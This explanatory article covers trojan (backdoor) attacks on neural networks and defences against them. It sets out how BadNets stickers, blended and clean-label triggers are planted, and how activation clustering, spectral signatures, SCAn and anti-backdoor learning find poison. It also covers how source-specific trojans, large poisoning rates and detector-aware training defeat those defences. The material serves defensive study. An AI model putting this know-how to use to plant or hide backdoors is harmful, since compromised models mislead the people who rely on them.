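# Cleaning trojans out of training data and trained networks, and whether visible triggers are easier to clean

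## What is a trojan, and where can a defender look for it?

A trojan, often called a backdoor in the research literature, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. It appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. A network gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, sometimes billions of them, until it gives the right labels for a large set of examples. Anyone who can change the examples or the weights can therefore add a rule the user never asked for, and the user cannot find that rule by reading the weights as a programmer reads code. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep networks in 2017. Since then, they have tried to remove trojans mainly by deleting the attacker's examples from the training set or by altering the trained network so that the pattern stops working.

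### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues copied stop-sign images from the training set, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on the original and altered images together. The pasted picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the version.

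The yellow-square network classified 90.3% of stop signs with its sticker as speed-limit signs, compared with 94.2% for the bomb network and 93.7% for the flower network. On signs without stickers, the three networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without a trojan. A buyer testing the yellow-square or flower network on ordinary photographs would have had little reason for suspicion. The bomb network's accuracy was nearly three points below that of the clean network, with the loss concentrated in the speed-limit class. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the yellow-square network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

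In this example, the sticker is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target label, and each doctored image in the training set is a poisoned example. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes it only on inputs from outside the target class, because a network should label a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" even without the trigger. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both rates to be high, while the defender wants to push the attack success rate towards zero without lowering clean accuracy.

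### Labels and triggers

The poisoned stop signs are wrongly labeled as speed limit signs, so anyone looking through the "speed limit" folder would notice them. Researchers call poisoning with wrong labels dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains why simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images fails. A speed-limit sign with a sticker is still plainly a speed-limit sign, so the network can learn the label from the sign and is unlikely to connect it with the sticker. The paper's remedy is to alter the image slightly, so that it is hard to classify but the label still looks right, which pushes the network towards relying on the trigger. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need to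 poison a larger share of the data and still succeed less often. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) rates clean-label poison as far harder to detect, because checking labels against images reveals no mismatch.

Two kinds of trigger recur in almost every experiment. The sticker is a patch, which replaces some pixels and leaves the rest alone. If x is the original image, v the trigger image and m a mask marking where the patch goes, the poisoned image equals v wherever m is 1 and x wherever m is 0. The other standard trigger covers the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern into every pixel of a face photograph by the formula

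poisoned image = λ · v + (1 − λ) · x

where λ, the blend ratio, sets how strongly the pattern shows. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a sheet of random noise. At a ratio of 0.2 the cartoon is clearly there, like a watermark, while the noise is hard to notice. With 115 poisoned examples in a training set of around 600,000, the noise pattern reached an attack success rate of 97.43% when the attacker poisoned at a ratio of 0.2 and used a stronger 0.5 at test time. The cartoon needed much less in training: at a ratio of 0.02, and again 115 examples, it reached 83% against test images blended at 0.2.

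The two ratios need not match. In another experiment, the same researchers used purple sunglasses as the trigger, blending them into the training faces at a ratio of 0.2, where people have trouble spotting them, and showing them at full strength at test time. Fifty-seven poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. Black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, reached only 7.25% with the same number. If a visible trigger is one that a person looking at the input would notice, the same trigger can be visible to someone watching the camera but hard to see for someone reviewing the training set.

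A trigger can also be made to work only on inputs from certain classes, which is called a source-specific trojan. For example, a sticker might change how a network classifies stop signs but not warning signs. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* how the US government's TrojAI programme built such trojans. Its engineers also put the trigger on images from other classes but kept those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of class and trigger. The programme used both patches and whole-image triggers, such as colour filters like those in a photo app.

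### Two attackers

What a defender can do depends on how the attacker got in. Some attackers can only alter training data. They might belong to the team that collects it, or they might leave doctored images on the internet for somebody to scrape. The attacker Chen and colleagues considered knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set, and adds a few dozen examples at most. The person who then trains the network is honest and has all the poisoned examples.

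The other attacker supplies the finished model. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, and another who downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. A malicious supplier can poison the data, change the training procedure, or set weights by hand, so he may not have used poisoned examples at all. The customer usually checks the network by measuring its accuracy on her own test images, which contain no triggers. The supplier also has time to prepare for inspection. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the paper's trojan detector and added its suspicion score to the quantity that training minimises. The resulting networks always evaded the basic version of the detector and lost almost no clean accuracy or attack success.

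### Four places to act

A defender can look for a trojan in the training set by trying to pick out the poisoned examples, discarding them and training a fresh network on the rest. If this works, the new network never learns the trojan. This approach requires the training data, and normally at least one training run on the suspect data, because simple statistics on the raw images are not much use. When Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, they caught none of the poison in either of the two attacks they tried. Later methods look inside the network instead. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known of these, activation clustering. Some of these methods need no examples known to be clean, which helps when nobody can vouch for the data.

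A dataset-level defence is useless to someone who has a model but no data, and it cannot detect a trojan that the supplier wrote directly into the weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 with organisations in mind that get their models from vendors or public repositories. Reese and colleagues say these organisations often have little or no view of the original training data. Largely for this reason, TrojAI left dataset-level defences outside its initial scope, although it explored them to a limited extent. The programme built 19,264 test networks, roughly half of them with trojans, and its main task was to identify which ones had trojans by examining only the networks.

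Model-level detection is the task of deciding whether a finished network contains a trojan without seeing any triggered input. One approach, trigger inversion, searches for a small change that sends many different inputs to one label, to try to reconstruct the trigger. It works poorly when the trojan has no single target label, for instance when the trigger makes the network read every digit as the next one up. Xu and colleagues instead trained a collection of small networks, some clean and some with trojans, and then trained a classifier to tell them apart by their answers to ten tuned queries. This required clean data equal to 2% of the suspect network's training data. Most of the computing time went into training the small networks, which the defender has to do only once for a given task.

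However, a verdict does not repair the network, and it may be wrong. A network that is merely bad at telling two classes apart can look like it has a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI.

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and screen **each incoming input**, either rejecting inputs that seem to carry a trigger or processing every input to destroy any trigger it contains. This works against both attackers. For someone who downloaded the model, these inputs are also the only place the real trigger appears. The screen has to run on every input for as long as the network is in use, and in a car it has to run fast. The two screening methods that Xu and colleagues compared also need clean examples. The trojan stays in the network, so a triggered input that gets past the screen can still activate it.

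Removal methods change the weights of the trained network, for example by deleting some neurons or training it further. They do not need the original training set, though many use a smaller set of clean examples, and they can in principle work against either attacker. By the standard Guo and colleagues set, removal should bring attack success close to zero and keep clean accuracy about what it was before.

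Researchers disagree about when to use removal. Xu and colleagues argue that detection should come first, because most models in circulation are clean and removal takes computing time and reduces accuracy. The argument is sound if the detector is good, but any trojans it misses go into service. A cautious owner of an important system might therefore prefer to treat every model and accept the extra computing time and lower accuracy. TrojAI added removal in its second phase, on the ground that throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Its final report still lists complete removal as an unsolved problem.

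### Easy to see and easy to clean

A person sorting photographs would surely find a yellow square on a stop sign easier to deal with than a faint haze over the whole picture. But most of the defences above do not sort photographs, and treating "easy to see" as "easy to clean" confuses three different properties.

- **Visible to a person.** Someone looking at the input would notice the trigger. This is a fact about images and eyes, and says nothing yet about the network.
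- **Separable in the activations.** Activations are the numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given input. A trojan is separable if poisoned and clean examples with the same label form distinct groups there. Many dataset-level defences depend on this.
- **Removable from the weights.** Some change to the trained network stops the trigger from working and leaves clean accuracy largely intact.

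The stop-sign experiment already contains hints of the last two. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the deepest of the layers that pick out visual features) that fired only when the trigger was present, which is the kind of trace a defender would hope to find in the activations. They then retrained the layers after that one on clean Swedish traffic signs. The trojan survived despite this clear trace, because the retraining didn't change the neurons that responded to the trigger. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while the trigger lowered the score of a network retrained from a clean original by only 2.5 points.

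A trojan whose trigger is hard to see can still leave a strong trace inside the network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) distinguishes hiding in the input, in the network's internal features and in its parameters, and notes that attacks invisible in the input can stand out more in the features than patches and blends do. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured all three on the same attacks. WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, often left little mark on the input, but its marks inside the network were not uniformly faint. Grond, which is designed to limit changes to the parameters, tended to leave a small mark there, but its mark on the input was not correspondingly faint. These measurements show how much a trojan stands out. The only way to tell whether a method can remove it is to run the method and then test the trigger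 again.

If a person can see the trigger, are the poisoned examples also easier to separate in the activations, and is the trojan easier to remove from the weights? An attacker can also train an evasive trojan, so that the finished network looks like a clean one to model-level detectors. Does that resemblance make the trojan easier or harder to remove from the weights?

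## How does activation clustering find poisoned training examples?

Activation clustering is a dataset-level defence. It runs the training examples through the network trained on them, sorts each class into two groups by their activations, and checks whether one of the groups is poison. Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and believed it was the first method that could find this kind of poison without any examples known to be clean. One earlier set of proposals had assumed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted images of handwritten digits. Other defences looked for training examples that lowered a network's accuracy, which doesn't help against a trojan because the damage shows only on triggered inputs, and the defender has none to test with.

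Activation clustering is meant to defend against an attacker who can alter only the training data. Chen and colleagues tested it on three datasets. The simplest was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and they labelled each triggered digit as the next one up, with nines becoming zeros. The second dataset was traffic signs cropped from video and scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels. They used it to repeat the stop-sign attack, with a Post-it-like note near the bottom of each doctored stop sign. The third was Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative.

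### Why poison should form its own group

The trojaned network gives an ordinary speed-limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label. It responds to features it has learned to associate with speed limits in the ordinary sign, and to the features of a stop sign together with the note in the doctored one, so the two images produce different numbers inside the network.

Chen and colleagues checked this by plotting the activations of a poisoned digit class, the poisoned speed-limit class and the poisoned negative reviews in three dimensions. In each plot the examples fell into two separate clouds. The positive reviews, which contained no poison, formed a single cloud.

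Their explanation is that a network with a successful trojan can still tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs, so it has to keep the activations of those two classes apart. A poisoned stop sign with a note on it still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should be fairly close to those of other stop signs and some distance from those of real speed-limit signs. Training doesn't push the network to separate different kinds of speed-limit signs, since they all have the same label. The differences within a clean class should therefore be smaller than the difference between clean and poisoned examples.

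### From the training set to two clusters

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a network on the whole untrusted training set, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through that network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which comes just before the output.
3. Group the recorded activations by label.
4. Within each group, compress the activations of each example to ten numbers.
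5. Split each group into two clusters.

Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because including the other layers made detection on MNIST worse. Earlier layers pick up simple visual features that are much the same in poisoned and clean images, so including them may only add noise.

The paper's text describes grouping examples by their training labels, but its formal algorithm groups them by the labels the network predicts. This makes little difference if the network has learned its training set well. If the network predicts a different label for many of the examples, grouping by predicted label could put some poisoned examples in a different group.

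The method compresses each example's activations before clustering them because near and far points are hard to tell apart when there are very many dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for a small number of directions along which the data vary independently. It worked better than principal component analysis, the more common technique, which keeps the directions with the most variation. Compressing to six, ten or fourteen dimensions gave roughly equal results.

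Activation clustering splits the examples into two groups, poisoned and clean, with a simple clustering algorithm called k-means. K-means starts with k centre points (here, two), assigns every example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The researchers also tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

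### Is either cluster poison?

K-means with k = 2 returns two clusters for every class, whether or not the class contains poison. For example, it might split a clean class of sevens into upright and slanted ones. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests to distinguish a split like that from a separation between poisoned and clean data.

The most reliable one, which they call exclusionary reclassification, removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and asks the new network to label the removed examples. Let l be the number that it gives their original label, and p the number that it gives the most common other label. The defender then compares the ratio l/p with a threshold T, for which the paper recommends a default of 1:

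l/p > T: the cluster is clean

l/p < T: the cluster is poison

The new network wasn't trained on the suspect examples, so it hasn't learned to connect their trigger with the target label. It should label a doctored stop sign as a stop sign. In the poisoned "zero" class of MNIST, the new network labelled only 1% of the removed cluster as zeros and 90% as nines, the source class. The ratio of zeros to nines is about 0.01, far below the threshold. When the class contained no poison, the network labelled 96% of the removed cluster as zeros.

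This test also shows which class the poison came from, which helps the defender repair the network later. However, it requires at least one more training run, and it depends on the poison having wrong labels. With clean-label poison, a new network that classifies every removed image correctly will give each one the label it already has, so the cluster will appear unpoisoned.

Another test, which takes much less computation, compares the sizes of the two clusters. In the experiments, k-means put over 99% of the poison in a different cluster from the clean data, so a class with 15% poison split roughly 15 to 85. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who is confident that an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class can treat any cluster below that share as poison.

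The remaining test measures how well two clusters fit the data, using the silhouette score. For each example, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance from the members of the other cluster. The score for that example, in the form given in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.silhouette_score*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, is

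s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the class is the average over all its examples. An example that is 4 units from its own cluster on average and 5 from the other scores (5 − 4)/5, or 0.2. The maximum is 1, when the clusters are tight and far apart. A score near zero means that the examples are about as close to the other cluster as to their own, so the split is probably arbitrary. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, or preferably one based on trusted clean data if there is any.

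### A poisoned class of film reviews

In the poisoned class of negative reviews, for example, k-means produced clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, so the smaller one held about 9% of the class. Without poison, the same class split 56% to 44%. The silhouette score was 0.30 with the poison and 0.07 without it. Exclusionary reclassification also suggested poisoning, since the new network classified 95% of the removed reviews as positive.

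Chen and colleagues then examined the clusters with a standard technique that summarizes the main topics in a collection of texts as short lists of word stems. The large cluster produced words typical of bad reviews, such as "bad", "dull" and "never". In the small cluster, "travelerthehors" came first in both topics, followed by words like "good", "fun" and "funni". Someone who had never heard of the trigger could have found it from these lists. One review in the small cluster called its film the "best indie of the year, so far" but was labeled negative.

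For images, the equivalent is a mosaic of thumbnails of all the pictures in a cluster, or a single picture that averages them. The mosaic for the suspect speed-limit cluster consisted of stop signs with notes on them. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the free software in which IBM released the method. In its example, one of the two mosaics for images labelled five is full of fours with a small dot in the corner. A reviewer can reject that cluster even without noticing the dot, because the digits are plainly fours.

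This is much less work than reading through the training set. The clustering has already grouped the suspicious examples, so the reviewer only has to look at two mosaics or word lists per class.

### How well did it separate poison from clean data?

On MNIST, with a 10% poisoning rate, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean. The lowest accuracy for any digit was 99.89%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

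For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same compression and clustering on the raw pixels. Accuracy was only 58.6%, even though the trigger is visible in those pixels. Labeling every image clean would have been about 90% accurate. The F1 score is a more informative measure, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poison with the share of all poison that the method flags. It was 99.96% for the activations and 15.8% for the pixels. For four of the ten digits, clustering the pixels found almost none of the poison.

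The corner pattern covers little of the image, so differences in handwriting probably affected the pixel clusters more than the trigger did. Clustering pixels worked much better at 33% poison, with 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%. At that rate, a third of the "zero" class was nines, and the difference between the two digits may have been enough to separate them. Chen and colleagues didn't try raw inputs on the other two datasets, because the method had already done badly on an easy one.

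Activation clustering scored perfectly on both the film reviews and the traffic signs, with the signs tested at 15% and 33% poison. The researchers couldn't get the sign trojan to work when poison made up 10% or less of the target class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would catch less poison in a network that did learn from it.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, activation clustering found the poison even when the examples within a class varied widely. They merged sevens, eights and nines into a single class and poisoned it with triggered fours, fives and sixes. K-means separated poisoned from clean data with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the data by digit. Accuracy was 100% when they added poisoned stop signs and speed-limit signs to the class of warning signs, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights.

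These results support the paper's explanation of why the method works. Once sevens and nines shared a label, the network never had to learn to tell them apart, and a plot of the merged class showed them much closer to each other than to the poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were close to ordinary fours, fives and sixes.

### Weaker results from the automatic tests

After separating the poison, the defender still has to recognise when a split means poison, and the results for this step were less even. The table gives the size of the smaller cluster and the silhouette score for each class that Chen and colleagues evaluated, with and without poison. Poison made up about 30% of the warning signs, roughly 9% of the negative reviews and 15% of every other class.

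| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
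| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The silhouette score fails most clearly on the warning-sign class, where it was 0.09 with or without poison, although the paper says that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes when clean. Poisoning digit 2 raised its score only from 0.08 to 0.10. Three clean classes scored 0.11, so no single cut-off separates all the poisoned classes from the clean ones. A cut-off of 0.12 would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes without any false alarms, but a defender without clean data could not know to choose it.

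Cluster sizes can also be nearly the same with and without poisoning. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71 and the clean fours split 30 to 70, so a defender couldn't tell them apart by size alone.

Exclusionary reclassification handled every class correctly, including the warning signs, where the new network gave 99% of the removed cluster a source label. Its least convincing result was for the speed-limit signs, where the network classified only 45% of the removed images as stop signs, although the ratio was still well under 1. Some of the ratios in the paper don't match the rounded percentages printed beside them, but none is close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best of the automatic tests.

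People who use the method now may be using one of the tests that take less computation. The default in TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, the documentation for a separate software library, combines silhouette score and cluster size. If the score is above 0.1, it flags any cluster that holds less than 35% of its class. On the rounded figures in the table, that rule would miss the poisoned warning signs and wrongly flag part of the clean class of merged digits. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has an even simpler option called "smaller", which treats the cluster with fewer examples as poison, according to its current documentation page, *art.defences.detector.poison*. Used alone on a clean class, this setting would flag up to half of the data. The toolbox also includes exclusionary reclassification, which rechecks the suspicious clusters.

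### Repairing the network

After finding the poisoned examples, the defender can delete them and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues also propose a shortcut, which is to correct the poisoned examples' labels and continue training the existing network on them. For example, a stop sign with a note on it is relabelled as a stop sign, so the network learns that the note doesn't change the label. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is, because every relabelled example already contains it.

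In a test on an MNIST network trained with 33% poison, training on the relabelled examples took 14 epochs (passes through the training data) to converge, compared with 80 for a new network. Each of the 14 epochs also took less computation, because it covered only the relabelled images rather than the full dataset used for the new network.

Before the repair, the network got 31% to 35% of test images wrong, depending on the digit. Afterwards it got 0% to 1.6% wrong. The test images were a mixture of clean and triggered ones, and we would expect an initial error rate of about a third if a third of them had the trigger and nearly all of those fooled the network. The paper doesn't report the attack success rate and clean accuracy separately, but the low overall error after the repair suggests that the trojan rarely still worked, unless triggered images were a very small part of the test.

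This was a favourable case, with one simple trigger and nearly perfect detection. A defender who missed some of the poison, or relabelled clean images by mistake, would be training on worse data. Chen and colleagues didn't report the same repair for the traffic signs or the reviews.

### What the method takes for granted

The cluster-size and silhouette tests both assume that poison is a minority of its class. This is a stronger requirement than being a minority of the training set. Guo and colleagues use separate symbols for the two: α for the poisoned share of the whole training set, and β for the poisoned share of one class. If an attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them, and the target class originally made up a share q of the dataset, then

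β = α / (α + q)

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. The poisoned photographs had a white square in the corner. His version of the method flagged a cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. It found 91.6% of the poisoned photographs when they made up 1% of the dataset, and 96.0% when they made up 5%. When they made up 10%, it found none in any of five runs, and the trojan worked on 97.2% of triggered test images.

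The formula explains the sudden drop. At 5%, poison makes up a third of the target class, just under the 35% limit. At 10%, there are 5,000 poisoned images alongside 5,000 real ones, so poison is half of the class and a cluster containing all of it is too big to flag. Poison reaches the limit at about 5.4% of the dataset. In a dataset with a thousand equal classes, it would reach the limit at little more than 0.05%. Chen and colleagues quote their percentages per class and went no higher than 33%, so they never reached the limit.

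K-means may have separated the poison well in Tamang's 10% runs, with only the size rule failing. Exclusionary reclassification has no size limit and might have caught the poison, but he didn't include it. His paper is a single-author preprint, and his set-up differs from the original in other ways, including using principal component analysis for compression.

The method also relies on the network having learned to tell its classes apart. If it confuses the source class with the target class, their activations will overlap and the poisoned examples may be grouped with the clean ones. A poorly learned class might also split in two even without an attack. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Tamang got no false alarms in three of five runs, but in the other two the method flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images (3.46% and 3.00%). His networks classified only about 78% of clean test images correctly, which may have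 contributed to the false alarms, though he doesn't explain them. On a set of 4,708 chest X-rays he had no false alarms in five runs, and the method found at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate he tried.

The method also depends on a trigger that gives the poisoned examples something in common. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested it on poison with no explicit trigger and reported an F1 score no higher than 0.40, even when 20% of the training data was poisoned.

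Finally, the method assumes that the attacker controls only the data. An attacker who also runs the training can make the network produce similar activations for poisoned and clean examples. Chen and colleagues argued that this would be difficult for an attacker without that control, because he has to prepare his examples before he knows the network's design or training settings. He could add noise calculated to make each poisoned image's activations resemble those of the target class, but he would probably need to add similar noise to every input he later wanted misclassified, so a plain sticker would no longer be enough. The researchers saw no obvious way around the defence and called for more work. Attackers later found ways to defeat it, and the toolbox's documentation now warns of the method's limitations.

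## What other methods clean a training set, and what do they all assume?

Activation clustering, from 2018, sorts the examples in each class into two groups. Spectral signatures, from the same year, gives every example a score. Two later methods are SCAn, a statistical test that compares each class with the others, and anti-backdoor learning, which uses how fast a network learns each example. All four can catch poisoned examples that carry an ordinary sticker. Each relies on an assumption about what the attacker's examples do to the network, and several attacks succeed by making that assumption false.

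### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, treated poison as a problem of finding outliers. A poisoned class contains many clean examples and a few poisoned ones. If the two kinds have different average activations, the poison stretches the class in one direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes four steps for each class:

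1. Record every example's activations at a late layer and subtract the class average.
2. Find the direction v in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores.

As a formula,

score = ((activations − class average) · v)²

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method deletes 1.5 times that many examples from every class, to allow for errors in the ranking. The defender then trains a new network on the remaining examples.

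Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per image, and a class has eight clean images and two poisoned ones. The class average is (3, 6).

| Images | Activations | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (0, 5) or (0, 7), two of each | (−3, −1) or (−3, 1) | 9 |
| Four clean | (2, 5) or (2, 7), two of each | (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Two poisoned | (11, 6) | (8, 0) | 64 |

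The squared distances from the average add up to 168 for the first number and 8 for the second, so v points along the first. If the defender assumes that at most two images are poisoned, the method deletes both poisoned images and one clean one.

Now suppose the clean images vary more in some harmless way, so that their second number is 1 or 11 instead of 5 or 7. The total for the second number rises to 200, and v now points along the second number. Every clean image scores 25 and the poisoned images score 0. The method would delete three clean images and keep all the poisoned ones, even though the poisoned images' activations haven't changed.

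Tran and colleagues proved that, in a large class, the scores separate poisoned from clean examples if

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / β

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction and β is the poisoned share of the class. In the example, the left side is 100. The right side is 30 for the first set of clean images and 750 for the second. The scores can still work when the condition fails, but it shows what makes poison hard to find. If the attacker halves the poisoned share, the squared distance needed for the guarantee doubles.

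The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a single coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In 14 of the 16 main tests, at most ten poisoned images remained after the deletion. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, for planes labelled as birds with a grey pixel as the trigger. The retrained network still classified only 2.0% of triggered planes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images, so the remaining images were apparently too few to plant the trojan again.

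Like activation clustering, the method failed on raw pixels but worked on a merged class, here cats and dogs labelled "pets", with poisoned cars added.

Because the spectral signatures method deletes a fixed number of examples, it discards good data when nothing is poisoned. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that on clean CIFAR-10 data, the method discarded 15% of the images and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%.

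### One group or two?

Spectral signatures examines one class at a time, so it provides no baseline for judging whether a large spread is normal. SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) estimates what is normal from the other classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for tasks such as recognising faces and traffic signs, where every class varies in the same ways. Any face can smile or turn to the side, and any sign can be in the shade.

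SCAn treats an image's activations as the sum of two parts:

activations = identity of the class + variation

It assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images. For each class in the suspect data, SCAn then fits one description with a single identity and another with two identities, as there would be if the class contained real speed-limit signs and doctored stop signs. It compares the two descriptions with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the second one fits:

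J = sum over all images of (distance to the class centre)² − (distance to the centre of the image's own group)²

The distances are in units of normal variation, so a difference counts for less in a direction where clean images vary more. This would help in the example that the spectral score got wrong, where the clean images had a variance of 1 in the first number and 25 in the second. If we divide the squared differences by these variances, the squared distances to a single centre add up to 176, and those to separate clean and poisoned centres add up to 16. J is therefore 160, while the best split of the eight clean images alone gives a J of only 8.

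Two groups fit any class a little better than one does, so SCAn flags only classes whose J is far from the median for all classes. This stops working if an attacker targets more than half of the classes. But when Tang and colleagues tried such an attack on a large set of photographs, the network's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

SCAn needs clean data, which is a disadvantage compared with activation clustering, but in one test clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough. It still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. It needed more clean data when there were several triggers, each aimed at a different class. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss infected classes once there were eight triggers.

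### Examples the network learns too quickly

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, looked at training loss instead of activations. The loss for an example measures how far the network's answer is from the label, and training works by reducing it. They tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, and found that the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images for every attack. For six of the attacks, the loss on those images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

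A network has to learn many features to recognise cats in different poses, but it can learn a sticker trigger as a single rule. The more effective an attack was, the faster the loss on its examples fell. An attacker who wants a trojan to work after only a few poisoned examples needs a trigger that is easy to learn.

However, deleting the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well by itself. Some poisoned images have a high loss early on, and many clean images have a low one later. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it trains the network to minimise

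sign(loss − 0.5) × loss

When an image's loss is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual, and when it is below 0.5, training raises it. The loss on clean images tends to stay near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that many end up well below 0.5.

The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it minimises

average loss on the other images − average loss on the images set aside

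The minus sign makes the network unlearn the labels of the set-aside images. If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least 90% of the poisoned images remain in the data the network trains on normally. Unlearning still works because all the poisoned images depend on the same link between trigger and target label, and a small sample of them is enough to break it. The defender doesn't need any clean data.

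Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence. Li and colleagues say their networks perform as well as ones trained on clean data, but the averages don't quite support this, since their clean-data network reached 89.1%. Using the method on a dataset with no poison lowered accuracy by less than a point, to 88.4%.

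After cleaning, a patch still worked 3.0% of the time, a blended image 16.2%, and an attack that combines features of two ordinary classes 29.8%. The researchers suspect that blended patterns are harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar ones. The method could also handle much more poison than a rule based on cluster size. With half of the dataset poisoned, it reduced the patch's success rate to 5.0% and the blend's to 27.3%. At 70% poison, the patch's rate was still 5.0%, but the blend's was 62.3%.

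### When poison and clean examples overlap

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCAn all assume latent separability, which Qi and colleagues define as poisoned and clean examples forming separate clusters in the target class, while every other class forms one cluster. Tang and colleagues say that SCAn doesn't need the poison to look very different from clean data, and it can separate groups that k-means mixes. But it still needs the poisoned class to have two centres. If there is only one, its score J will be as low as for any other class.

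Source-specific trojans weaken the separation between poisoned and clean images. The network has to combine the trigger with features of the original object, so the poisoned images no longer share one dominant signal. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 traffic-sign networks with ordinary trojans and the same number with source-specific ones, then set each defence to catch 95% of the infected classes. Activation clustering wrongly flagged none of the clean classes for ordinary trojans but 77.5% for source-specific ones, compared with 0% and 0.15% for SCAn.

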